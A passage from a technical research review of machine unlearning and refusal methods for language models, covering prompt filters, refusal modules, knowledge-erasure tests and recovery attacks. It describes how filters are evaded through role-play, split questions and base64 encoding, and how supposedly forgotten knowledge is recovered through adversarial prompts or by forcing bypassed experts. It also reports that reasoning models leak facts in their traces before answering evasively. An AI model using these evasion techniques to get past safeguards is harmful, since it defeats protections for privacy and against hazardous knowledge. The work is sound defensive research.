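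The method also depends on descriptions from another model. Replacing ChatGPT's descriptions with Gemini's or Claude's changed the final CRR by less than two points, though Claude's reduced the answer rate from 92.9% to 88.3%. Using five descriptions of each kind instead of 20 lowered the CRR to 84.5% and the answer rate to 85.8%. These results are reassuring for categories such as bison and grenades, which language models describe well and image encoders recognise well. Like LUMoE's gate, CORE would probably perform poorly on private individuals, because descriptions of Alice's hair and glasses would fit many other people.

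All the evidence for CORE comes from one research group, which also ran the competing methods. The tests used two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, which date from 2023 and are small by current standards. An independent test on a newer model would also help settle how the relevance formula works in practice.

The refusers also have no effect on questions without a picture, because they change only the picture information that reaches the language model. For example, CORE does not change the original model's response to a text-only question about how to make a grenade. A text-only version would need refusers elsewhere in the model, and nobody has published a test of one.

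Since the language model stays frozen, setting $\beta$ to zero also restores its original answers. For language models that already have a mixture-of-experts design, *GRIP* (2026) distinguishes between erasing knowledge from the experts' weights and hiding it by changing the router. An attacker with access to the weights can force the model to use the bypassed experts, and *GRIP*'s constraints on the router reduced the knowledge recovered in this way from 11% to 3%. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that in the DeepSeek and Qwen families, material to be forgotten activates several experts, so changing only one is not enough. CORE's refusers are added to the model and never held the forgotten knowledge, so training them leaves that knowledge in the frozen model.

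## Leaving the model unchanged and checking each prompt

Adapters and refusers don't change the original weights, but the developer has to train something for every forget request. A simpler design needs no training for new requests. A program compares each prompt with a list of stored requests and returns a refusal if one matches. Otherwise, the original model answers. The gates that choose adapters make a similar comparison, but here a match leads directly to a refusal. The main tests of this design used text-only models.

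Because no weights change, a later request cannot overwrite an earlier refusal or damage the model's general ability. A new request also takes effect as soon as the program stores it, whereas retraining leaves the information exposed until training ends.

The claim about earlier refusals has a short proof. Let $s_i$ be a prompt's similarity to stored request $i$, and suppose the program refuses whenever

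$$\max(s_1,\dots,s_m)\ge\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed threshold. As with O³'s detectors, adding another request cannot lower the maximum, so a prompt that gets a refusal today will get one after any number of further requests. Refusal forgetting is therefore zero by design, as it is for LUMoE. Mistakes last in the same way, since a harmless question that the program blocks stays blocked.

### How CURaTE compares a prompt with a request

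*CURaTE* makes this comparison with a sentence embedder, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector. Ordinary embedders place sentences on the same topic close together, which is too coarse here. A question about a country's oil reserves is close in topic to one about its wine production, but a forget request may cover only the first.

The researchers therefore trained an embedder with 109 million parameters to separate such pairs. They took 6,000 questions from a public dataset and had a language model write a paraphrase of each, a lookalike with a different answer, and a lookalike of the paraphrase. This gave 18,000 pairs, a third with the same meaning and two thirds "hard negatives", which look alike but differ in meaning. If $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of a pair, the loss is

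$$L=\tfrac12\left[y\,d^2+(1-y)\max(0,\,0.5-d)^2\right],$$

with $y=1$ for paraphrases and $y=0$ for hard negatives. A hard negative with a similarity of 0.9 has a loss of 0.08, and training pushes the two questions apart until their similarity falls to 0.5. A paraphrase with the same similarity has a loss of only 0.005.

The hard negatives made the embedder's flags much more accurate. Averaged over four benchmarks after the final stage, the finished embedder flagged 93% of forget questions, and 90% of the questions it flagged were forget questions. When the researchers used random unrelated questions as negatives, it flagged almost 100% of forget questions, but only 58% of its flags were correct, compared with 78% before any extra training. Training with random negatives probably made the embedder match questions that only shared a topic.

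None of this training uses the forget requests, so the same embedder can work with any list of them. When a forget request arrives, the program stores its vector. When a prompt arrives, the program finds the most similar stored vector, and if the similarity reaches the threshold (0.8 or 0.9, depending on the benchmark), it returns a randomly chosen stock refusal. In the ten-stage test, storing a stage's requests took 0.04 seconds and checking a prompt took 0.01 seconds. The methods that change the model's weights took 3 to 5.5 minutes per stage.

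Because the refusal is chosen at random, it gives no reason specific to the request. The program identifies which stored request matched, so a developer could attach a fitting reason to each stored request.

### CURaTE on four benchmarks

The longest test used RETURN, a benchmark about real people with Wikipedia pages. Each of its ten stages added requests from three more people to remove half of the facts about them, for a total of 30 people. The other tests had three stages on *TOFU*'s invented authors, three on TruthfulQA's misleading questions and four on school science subjects. The researchers reworded the forget questions for testing because exact copies would have been trivial to match.

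The table shows how much of the true answer's wording the replies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, contained after ten stages of RETURN.

| Method | Forget questions | Same people, facts to keep | Other people | Lookalike questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.612 | 0.577 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PO | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.239 |
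| UniErase | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.598 | 0.799 |
| GUARD | 0.095 | 0.208 | 0.270 | 0.230 |
| CURaTE | 0.085 | 0.560 | 0.607 | 0.806 |

By the tenth stage, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO had left the model unable to answer anything. With PO, the model scored 0.464 on questions about other people after the first stage, but by the tenth PO had suppressed nearly all answers. UniErase edits the weights so that questions from the forget set trigger a special "unlearning" token. It kept the model useful, but the model still gave most of the answers it was meant to forget.

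GUARD shows that a model can lose ability even when its weights are unchanged. It trains a classifier for each set of requests and blocks the stored wording while the model writes. Across three benchmarks, only 35% of the questions its classifier flagged at the last stage were forget questions, so the model's replies to harmless questions got worse.

CURaTE's perfect result on lookalikes is less impressive because these questions contain no names. The researchers barred names to avoid false claims about real people, so the lookalike for "How many films did Ingmar Bergman direct?" asks how many colours a rainbow has. Questions about facts the model should keep about the same people are a harder test, and CURaTE lost little on them. On *TOFU*, it cut overlap on forget questions from 0.509 to 0.043, while overlap on lookalikes, again without names, went from 0.599 to 0.597.

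TruthfulQA's lookalikes are closer to the forget questions, and over-refusal is visible there. After three stages, CURaTE's replies to forget questions had a similarity of 0.99 to stock refusals, but its score on lookalikes was 0.593, compared with 0.701 for the original model and 0.034 for PO.

Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a general question set, also fell during the TruthfulQA test, from 82.6% for the original model to 82.3%, 81.9% and 81.5% after the three stages. The weights had not changed, so the likely cause is false matches with the growing list. The loss is small, but it weakens the claim in *CURaTE* that preservation is near-perfect over any number of updates.

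On the science test, O³'s accuracy was low on the original forget questions, at most 21% in any stage, but not on paraphrases, which shows why it matters to test reworded questions. Every method ran only once on each benchmark.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the program has stored the question "Why did Alice leave the clinic in May?" and compares new prompts with it, giving these invented similarity scores. The paraphrase "What made Alice quit the clinic in May?" scores 0.94, the harmless question "Why did the clinic close in May?" scores 0.83, and "Was Alice ill when she gave up her job?", which touches on the same private fact, scores 0.76. If the program refuses prompts that score above 0.9, it misses the question about illness. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 catches that question but also blocks the harmless one. No threshold gets all three right, because the harmless question scores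 higher than the one about illness.

Over many prompts, the developer has to weigh the two kinds of error. Imagine 10,000 questions, 100 of which a forget request covers:

| Threshold | Forget questions missed | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 400 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents 13 disclosures but causes 50 more wrong refusals, or about four for each disclosure prevented. Lowering it further to 0.7 prevents only five more disclosures, with 68 more wrong refusals for each. A developer might accept that many wrong refusals to stop a model from giving instructions to make a weapon, but not to stop it from revealing an author's birthday.

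Deliberate evasion is a reason to choose a lower threshold. On the final RETURN stage, *CURaTE* caught 78% of role-playing prompts at a threshold of 0.8 and 96% at 0.7. When the user split a forbidden question into pieces, it caught 41% at 0.8 and just over 65% at 0.7. Encoding the question in base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of characters, largely defeated the check. The main RETURN results used a threshold of 0.9, which can catch no more of these attacks than 0.8.

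### Refusal rules that a language model reads

A second check can correct some of the embedder's mistakes. *ICCU* uses similarity only to pick out suspicious prompts, which a language model then checks against written rules.

To make the rules, the program embeds a request's examples and groups similar questions into clusters. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a one-sentence rule describing what the questions have in common, for example that the user wants detailed instructions for making hazardous chemical or biological agents. The developer keeps each rule and the average vector of its cluster, and can delete the examples. To withdraw a request, the developer deletes its rules.

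The program measures each prompt's distance from the nearest cluster average. If the distance is too large, the model answers as usual. Otherwise the program retrieves the three closest rules and applies them in one of two modes. In the separate-filter mode, one call to a language model returns "yes" or "no" on whether any rule applies, and a second call writes the answer if none does. In the single-call mode, the model returns the "yes" or "no" together with a candidate answer, and the program replaces that answer with a refusal if the result is "yes".

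The researchers tested both modes on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with biology, cybersecurity and chemistry as successive requests. They used MMLU, a broad exam, to measure over-refusal and general ability. All figures are percentages.

| Model and mode | Biology refused | Cybersecurity refused | Chemistry refused | MMLU refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
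| Llama-3-8B, filter | 96.8 | 97.1 | 93.4 | 3.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, single call | 97.7 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 5.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, filter | 96.0 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 3.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, single call | 91.1 | 88.8 | 96.6 | 2.8 | 73.3 |

The original models scored 60.6% and 74.7% on MMLU. Gradient ascent reduced the Llama model's score to 30.2%, and O³ reduced it to 49.8%. The single-call mode refused more questions on Llama, including more harmless ones, but on Qwen it missed 11% of the cybersecurity questions, twice as many as the filter.

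The single call saves little on ordinary questions. With Llama, the distance check alone flagged 5.0% of MMLU questions and the rules cleared about two fifths of those, so only about 2% of ordinary questions needed a second call in filter mode. The filter averaged 45 milliseconds per MMLU question, and the distance check alone would have taken 41. When a question should be refused, the filter needs only one short verdict. If that question is open-ended, the single-call mode also writes an answer and then discards it. If the program cannot read the verdict, it treats the verdict as "no" and releases the answer.

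Reading the rules reduced over-refusal from 5.0% to 3.1%, but the researchers may have used MMLU to set the distance threshold, so over-refusal on other material could be higher. *ICCU* describes a threshold that sends the closest 95% of a request's own examples to the rule check. In most of its tests with a single WMDP request, however, the distance check flagged more than 95% of those examples and exactly 5.0% of MMLU questions. When the researchers translated *TOFU* questions into Chinese, the filter refused 28% to 32% of those it should have answered, compared with at most 8% in English.

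### A detector with two signals

A prompt can also express a forbidden idea in words unlike any stored example. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRAGON*, combine similarity to stored prompts with the verdict of a trained classifier. For harmful knowledge, the score of a prompt $x$ is

$$f(x)=\mathbf{1}[p(x)>\tau_1]+\max_u \text{BERTScore}(u,x)+\text{ROUGE-L}(x).$$

The first term is 1 if the classifier's estimated probability of harm exceeds $\tau_1$. The other two measure how close the prompt is to the stored prompts $u$ in meaning and wording. The system intervenes if the total exceeds a second threshold. If that threshold is 1.5, the system would intervene on an unfamiliar weapons question that scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, and on a near copy of a stored prompt that the classifier missed but that scores 0 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. For private data, the score adds a point if the prompt contains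 a listed name, so the developer has to keep the names.

The detector needs no retain set matched to the forget requests, which helps developers who have lost access to the training data. It still needs harmless examples. Its harm classifier was trained on 300 synthetic harmful questions and on ordinary questions from MMLU, the benchmark also used to test general ability.

Wang and colleagues report that the detector flagged every *TOFU* forget question and 97% to 99% of those in WMDP. This test included only forget questions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Accuracy on MMLU did not change, staying at 68.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. This is indirect evidence that false alarms were rare, but the classifier had seen that kind of question in training.

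The paper is also unclear about whether new requests change the detector. The main text states that the detector needs no retraining for a new dataset, but an appendix describes lightly fine-tuning the classifier as requests arrive. A classifier trained on one request after another can itself forget, so the earlier proof would no longer apply.

When the detector finds a match, a second model writes step-by-step instructions and the original model composes the reply. These replies fit the question better than stock refusals. But for *TOFU*, the system also supplies an invented biography, and in the paper's illustration the occupations given for an author's parents change after the intervention. A false answer like this about a real person could do more harm than a refusal. Over *TOFU*'s three forget sets, the method scored 0.249 on a measure that combines forgetting, retention and stability,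 where lower is better. PO scored 0.315 and gradient ascent 0.935.

### From tens of requests to millions

A real service might store millions of requests, but the longest list tested in *CURaTE* held about 2,400 questions, and *ICCU* covers only three successive requests on each benchmark.

Search is a bigger obstacle than storage. A vector of 768 numbers takes about three kilobytes at ordinary precision, so a million would take about three gigabytes, and compression made CURaTE's store 20 times smaller with little loss of accuracy. Searching a million vectors exactly took 623 milliseconds per prompt. An approximate search took 115 milliseconds but found only about 79% of the ten closest entries. If the search misses the only matching entry, the model answers a question it should refuse. The proof that old refusals last applies only to exact search.

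False matches are harder to control, because each new entry can add some, just as each new detector can in O³. Suppose a developer wants no more than 1% of harmless questions to match anything on the list. If errors are independent, each entry can match at most about one harmless question in 100,000 when the list has a thousand entries, and one in 100 million when it has a million. These limits are looser if different entries tend to match the same harmless questions. Even so, a developer who raises the match threshold to limit over-refusal will lose some earlier refusals, so refusal forgetting can return without any change to the weights.

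Another weakness of ICCU is that the language model receives only the three closest rules, so as the list grows, rules from later requests could displace the one that covers a prompt. The effect was small with three requests. On *TOFU*'s largest forget set, the refusal rate fell from 95.5% with that set's rules alone to 92.5% with the rules for all three sets.

### Is this unlearning?

An unchanged model has unlearnt nothing when compared with a model retrained without the forget set. *CURaTE* therefore separates "parametric" unlearning, which alters the weights, from "behavioral" unlearning, which only has to keep the flagged information out of the replies. A filter counts as unlearning under the second definition, but this does not remove the practical objection.

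Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter. A developer who publishes a model cannot force people who download it to install the filter, and someone who steals the weights would leave it out. A team inside the company could also accidentally leave it out when building another product on the model. Weights changed by unlearning may still hold the knowledge, but extracting it usually takes more than running the model without a filter.

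Many people use a model only by sending prompts to a hosted service and receiving text, which is the setting Wang and colleagues assume. If the service reliably withholds a fact, its users gain nothing from the fact still being in the model. Some unlearning requests are meant only to prevent disclosure. *CURaTE* gives the examples of a company whose contract for confidential data has ended and a medical recommendation that has gone out of date. The company may later regain access, and removing an entry from a list is then much easier than teaching the model the material again.

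Checking each prompt is a good defence for hosted models if the filter is reliable, but the results on split and encoded questions show that a determined user can often get past it. A prompt check also doesn't cover what the model writes in reply. Someone who asks for a history of the clinic without mentioning Alice may still learn why she left. Checking the reply as well would help, but would add computation and delay.

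The defence is weaker for personal data. European law refers to erasure, and all three papers cite privacy law or the right to be forgotten as a motive, but a refusal rate cannot show whether withholding data satisfies that right. A filter could still protect Alice from the day she asks, while the developer prepares a model trained without her data. *CURaTE* similarly suggests retraining periodically when the list is very long, to absorb many of the stored requests.

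## Whether a lasting refusal shows that the knowledge is gone

A prompt filter leaves the model's knowledge intact by design, but refusal training changes the model itself, so the resulting refusals are easier to mistake for forgetting. The model may refuse because it no longer knows the answer, or because it has learnt to begin with "I don't know" while the answer remains in its weights. The rejection score and CRR are the same in both cases, no matter how many later unlearning requests the refusal lasts through.

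Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Li and colleagues and Jin and colleagues count a suitable refusal as success. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, object that a model trained to refuse may decline an open-ended question but still pick the right answer from a list. Others question whether a model that has forgotten something should refuse at all.

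### What a model that has forgotten should say

If Alice's data had never been in the training set, the model might still invent a plausible reason why she left the clinic instead of responding that it has no information, as language models often do. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses the behaviour of a model retrained without the data as its standard. In the paper's example from *TOFU*, its method, PINT, replaces forgotten facts about an invented author with plausible alternatives, as a retrained model does. The researchers also used PINT to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell almost to the level of guessing, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.2 points.

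By this standard, a refusal that a retrained model would not give is an error. It can also let a user guess who asked for deletion, for example if the model discusses the clinic's other former employees but refuses to discuss Alice. However, an invented answer about a real person could be false and damaging.

Chen and colleagues aim for what they call "honest ignorance", in which the model has lost the knowledge and admits it. They set three conditions. The model should decline questions about forgotten material but not other questions, and it should keep its general ability. When choosing from a list, it should not consistently rank the true answer first or last. A model that always ranks the true answer last must still be able to recognise it.

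### Why a silent model may still know

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to separate hiding an answer from erasing it. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $H$ the model's hidden representation of a question (the numbers inside the network) and $Y$ its reply. Because the model computes the reply from the hidden representation, a standard result gives

$$I(S;Y)\le I(S;H),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose that $S$ is one of four equally likely answers, so that identifying it takes two bits of information. If the model always replies "I don't know", the reply contains zero bits about $S$, but the hidden representation may still contain both.

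The paper attributes suppression to the decoder, which turns hidden representations into words, and erasure to the backbone, the layers before the decoder. It derives a lower bound on the information left in the hidden representations, and this bound depends only on the backbone. Tests of a model's replies alone therefore can't show whether the knowledge is gone. Refusal training often changes the backbone too, so it may still erase some knowledge.

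In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of unlearned models and found that many methods appear to work mainly because the final classifier no longer lines up with the features it receives. Those features still distinguish the forgotten material well.

### Training forgetting and refusal as separate goals

Forget-Aware Self-Distillation (FASD), Chen and colleagues' method for vision-language models, uses three losses. One is meant to remove the answer, another trains the model to respond that it doesn't know, and the third protects the answers that the model should keep.

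The first loss covers only the words that contain the answer. In "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it covers "Jasper Norwood" and ignores the rest. Let $A$ be the positions of those words, $c_t$ the text before position $t$, and $\pi_0$ the original model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{span}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\sum_{t\in A}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho_t)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_0(y_t\mid c_t)}.$$

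This is the NPO loss applied to each fragment of the answer separately. It avoids the problem Yoon and colleagues found, in which unlearning suppressed the stock phrase before a name more than the name itself. It also applies regardless of what the model currently replies, even if the model has already begun to refuse.

For the second loss, a frozen copy of the original model acts as a teacher. Its prompt tells it that the information is unavailable. The model in training writes a reply, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next fragment at each point. However, if the reply already contains "Jasper", the teacher tends to continue with "Norwood" despite its instructions. FASD therefore sets the probability of the forbidden fragments to zero and rescales the rest:

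$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v\notin B]}{\sum_{u\notin B}p(u)},$$

where $B$ is the set of forbidden fragments at that point. If the teacher gives "Norwood" a probability of 0.6 and two harmless continuations 0.3 and 0.1, the training targets become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. The model learns from these targets how to go on after it has started to reveal the name.

The third loss works in the same way on retain questions, except that the teacher's prompt contains the true answer and FASD blocks nothing.

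The researchers tested FASD on the fictitious people in MLLMU-Bench, with a single forget set of 5%. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly. The test questions are about the same people but use altered pictures and wording.

| Model | Forget questions, before | Forget questions, after | Test questions, before | Test questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
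| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.2 | 1.7 | 49.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 5.0 | 60.8 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7 | 19.2 | 41.7 | 35.8 |

FASD removed far more than the other methods on the forget questions. The 8-billion-parameter model still scored 54.2% on them after NPO and 30.8% after ASRU, the next best method after FASD. FASD's replies also scored between 4.42 and 5.00 on two quality ratings, while no other method scored above 3.04 on either. Accuracy on the retain questions rose slightly for both Qwen models.

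However, the 8-billion-parameter model still answered 40% of the test questions correctly, so most of what it had known about these people remained available when the picture and wording changed. Its refusals may also have carried over poorly to the test set. On open-ended questions, its score for giving the true answer fell from 0.613 to 0.080 on the forget set but only from 0.354 to 0.329 on the test set, and the smaller Qwen model's test score rose.

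The lowest scores in the table are also suspicious. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a model that gets 1.7% right is either declining to choose or avoiding the correct answer. If it is avoiding the correct answer, it fails Chen and colleagues' own first condition.

FASD trains an adapter, so a developer who wants to publish the model would have to merge the adapter into the weights and withhold the original.

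### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. R-TOFU, a version of *TOFU* for such models, showed that after standard unlearning, a model can state the facts it was meant to forget in its trace and then give an evasive answer. In that case the unlearning has failed at the first request, even if a tester who reads only final answers counts it as a success.

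*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) gives the example of Kalkidan Abera, an invented health writer. After unlearning with R-TOFU's own method, the model named one of her books in its reasoning and then answered the question. Another method, R²MU, disrupts the model's internal representations of the material to be forgotten. After R²MU, the model's reasoning broke down on 95% to 100% of the questions about that material, for example into an endless loop of fragments with no final answer. A measure of leaked facts alone would have missed this damage.

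REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's own method, changes none of the model's weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace for forgotten facts. When it finds one, REDaCT cuts the trace just before that sentence, inserts a learnt vector, and has the model continue from there. This repeats until the classifier finds no more forgotten facts or the process reaches a limit. REDaCT also checks the final answer.

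The researchers train the vector with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{idk}}+\max(0,\,m_f-L_{\text{forget}})+\max(0,\,L_{\text{retain}}-m_r).$$

The first term makes a refusal more likely after the cut. The second makes the leaking continuation less likely, but only until the continuation's loss reaches the margin $m_f$. If $m_f$ is 5 and the loss is 3, this term adds 2, and once the loss passes 5 it adds nothing. The third term trains the vector on ordinary reasoning only until that loss falls to $m_r$, because ordinary reasoning could otherwise become more likely than the refusal.

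Maccoby and Wang tested three forget sets, covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors in R-TOFU. They report a coherent refusal for every forget question, with no invented answers or collapsed reasoning. These refusals are not evidence that the model has forgotten the facts. The classifier usually intervenes because the model has just recalled the fact, so many of the refusals depend on the model still having the knowledge. The researchers describe REDaCT as mitigation during use rather than deletion from the parameters.

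### Right answers that still rank first

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows programme, looked for hidden knowledge in 23 public models that had undergone unlearning. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes the study, which they published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November 2026. The models had apparently forgotten hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Their accuracy on the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in WMDP's cybersecurity section had dropped towards the level of guessing, while their general performance held up.

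Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the original model gives the text of the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the text of the most likely wrong answer 0.005. After unlearning, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.00005. Both answers are now a hundred times less likely, but the right one is still four times as likely as the wrong one.

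Infobae reports two mechanisms. In the models that did best on the standard test, some neurons responded 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text after unlearning, but still only weakly to other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer, so unlearning had in effect added interference triggered by the topic. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. These methods also damaged the processing of unrelated text.

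In some models, reversing a very small part of the change made by unlearning brought back lost answers, while similar changes to randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge remains than the ranking alone, because a model with no knowledge of the subject could sometimes rank the right answer to a multiple-choice question first if it was the best-worded option. Testing a model retrained without the material would show how often this happens.

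The study did not test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack, and it did not cover Anthropic's commercial systems. According to Inc. Russia, the results do not prove that complete removal is impossible. They also concern refusal only indirectly, because methods such as gradient ascent and NPO don't train models to refuse.

In sequential unlearning, if forgetting depends on a few unusually active neurons, a later request that happens to change them could restore the model's knowledge of a whole subject at once.

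### Answers recovered through questions alone

Users of a hosted model can't inspect its probabilities or neurons, but they can ask questions in many ways. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how much such questioning reveals. Microsoft Research presented the work in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, which describes how knowledge can appear forgotten but still be recoverable.

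The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all of *TOFU*'s invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods to forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. Two methods only changed the prompt or added learnt vectors to it, and they had almost no effect by *TOFU*'s standard as the forget set grew. The other four (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO) changed the model itself. AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternatives, much as *Forget What Comes Next* recommends.

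The adversarial test used these four methods and the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. A second language model wrote prompts designed to recover the answers and revised them when they failed. A third model gave each reply a leakage score for how much of the true answer it revealed. The attack success rate is the share of replies that scored above 0.2.

Several of the four methods had a forget quality above 0.91, so the models they produced answered ordinary questions much like a model that had never seen the two authors. Attacks on the unlearned models succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Asking the questions plainly in seven other languages revealed information in only 2.95% of cases.

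The attack rates probably overstate how often a user would get a complete answer, because a score of 0.2 can mean a partial leak. The rates also depend on a judge's scores, which had a correlation of 0.924 with a simple measure of shared wording over 1,280 replies. But when the researchers checked ten replies by hand, they agreed with the judge on only seven, and ten replies are too few to show how much the rates should change.

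None of the four methods trains refusals, so the rates may not apply to PO. A trained refusal might be harder or easier to get around. Still, the results show that good scores on plainly worded questions are weak evidence that a fact cannot be extracted.

### Tests that may teach the answer again

A recovery test can also make unlearning look worse than it is. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that some tests add substantial new information to the model and may therefore reteach it the answer. It also finds that results vary so much between tasks that conclusions from one task may not hold for another.

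This objection applies most directly to tests that train the model further. If the new training data contains the forgotten facts, their return doesn't show whether the model still had any of that knowledge. Prompts that contain part of the answer can have the same problem. The objection is weak against tests that compare answer probabilities, because they don't train the model, although their list of options does include the right answer.

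Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test around this difficulty. They assume an attacker has some of the facts that the model was meant to lose, and test whether training on these recovers others. The choice of facts is crucial because a person's birthplace may help a model guess their nationality, but not an unrelated person's birthday. If training on some facts brings back others that nobody could infer from them, the weights must still have held the recovered facts. Layered Unlearning, described earlier, is meant to block this kind of recovery.

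### Experts that unlearning bypasses

*GRIP* found that ordinary unlearning in a mixture-of-experts model can change the router so that it sends questions away from the experts that store the relevant knowledge. The unlearning loss falls, but the knowledge remains in those experts.

The paper tracks this with routing stability, which is 1.0 if the router makes the same choices as before unlearning. Standard methods reduced it to about 0.2, while *GRIP* kept it above 0.94 by restricting changes to the router in a way that resembles COP's projection. Because training can no longer rely on changing the router's choices, it has to change the experts themselves.

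High stability is a useful check but does not prove erasure, because an expert can still compute an answer that later layers suppress, as Shone and Dunlap found in other models. Low stability also matters when unlearning requests come in sequence, because if forgetting depends on avoiding certain experts, a later update to the router could send questions back to them.

### Knowledge in parts that a developer can remove

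Another approach is to prepare for removal during the original training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes AE Studio's research with the company on knowledge that has both helpful and harmful uses. Virology, for example, can help someone design a vaccine or a pathogen. The method, GRAM, puts each category of this knowledge into its own removable module. A developer could leave out the virology module for the public and keep it for trusted researchers.

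The modules added in LUMoE and CORE contain the refusals, whereas a GRAM module contains the knowledge for a category. Removing that module should leave the model unable to answer questions in the category, so later unlearning would not need to preserve a refusal for it.

The approach depends on how cleanly training separates the knowledge, and the results are preliminary. Shone and Dunlap also suggest separating dangerous information during training. They suspect that after training it may be too closely tied to other knowledge to remove completely without losing things worth keeping. A method that fully erased it might therefore do worse on current tests, which reward models for keeping their general ability.

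A developer has to choose the categories before training. This suits virology and cybersecurity but not individual people, because no developer would build a module for each person who might later ask for deletion. Leaving the material out of the training data also requires choosing in advance, and it denies the material to trusted users.

### What nobody has measured over a sequence

Most of this evidence concerns one round of unlearning. Chen and colleagues tested a single forget set. Maccoby and Wang, like Gupta and colleagues, used forget sets of three sizes but treated them as separate tests. Shone and Dunlap examined finished models and did not follow them through successive requests.

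Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ to unlearn four topics in sequence, then checked the model's replies. They also compared the ordinary training loss on the true answers before and after unlearning. They count a rise on the forget questions, with no rise on the retain questions, as a sign that the model has lost the targeted knowledge.

However, the measure cannot distinguish forgetting from a well-learnt refusal. A model that almost always begins with "Unfortunately" assigns a low probability to every direct answer, right or wrong. In the invented example above, the loss on the right answer rises from 3.9 to 8.5, yet that answer still ranks first.

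A better test would combine the ranking with the triangular table from the start of the report. Let $K(i,j)$ be the share of request $j$'s questions on which the true answer ranks first among four options after step $i$. The tester would consider it alongside the refusal rate $R(i,j)$. If $R(3,1)$ is 0.95 and $K(3,1)$ is 0.70, the first request's refusals have lasted but much of the knowledge remains. A $K$ near 0.25 would be consistent with forgetting, and a $K$ near zero would suggest that the model has learnt to avoid the answer.

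Such a table would also show whether later requests gradually erase earlier material or expose it again. The test would need reworded questions, because FASD's results changed so much with the wording and pictures. It would also need wrong options that are phrased as well as the right one.

### What privacy, copyright and safety require

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025) finds fundamental mismatches between unlearning methods and what people hope they will achieve in law and policy. One reason is that people request unlearning for different purposes, and a lasting refusal serves some of these much better than others.

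The requirements for unlearning hazardous knowledge are strictest when attackers can obtain the model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that this case requires true forgetting, "which no current method reliably provides". It calls for removing the knowledge from the model's internal representations and testing the model against attackers who know which unlearning method the developer used. The requirements are looser for a hosted model, but its refusals must still withstand determined users. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) treats unlearning as one part of a wider safety framework, with some problems likely to need other solutions.

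In copyright disputes, whether a refusal is enough depends largely on what the owner objects to. A publisher worried about a chatbot reproducing its novels may be satisfied if a refusal or a check on the output reliably stops this, even if the model can still summarise the plots. If the complaint is that the weights contain a copy of the text, a refusal does not remove that copy. Inc. Russia raises a similar issue for companies that train models on internal documents and later have to remove trade secrets or material whose licence has expired.

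Privacy requires removing the knowledge as well as refusing to reveal it. Alice wants the model to stop revealing why she left the clinic, but she may also want the developer to stop holding that information, which a refusal does not achieve. Her request involves only a few facts, so retraining without them would barely reduce the model's abilities. Until the model is retrained, a general reply that it also gives about strangers would protect her better than a refusal written for her, because it would not reveal that she had asked. A general reply conflicts with the aim of giving each request its own fitting reason, but that aim makes more sense for weapons than for people.
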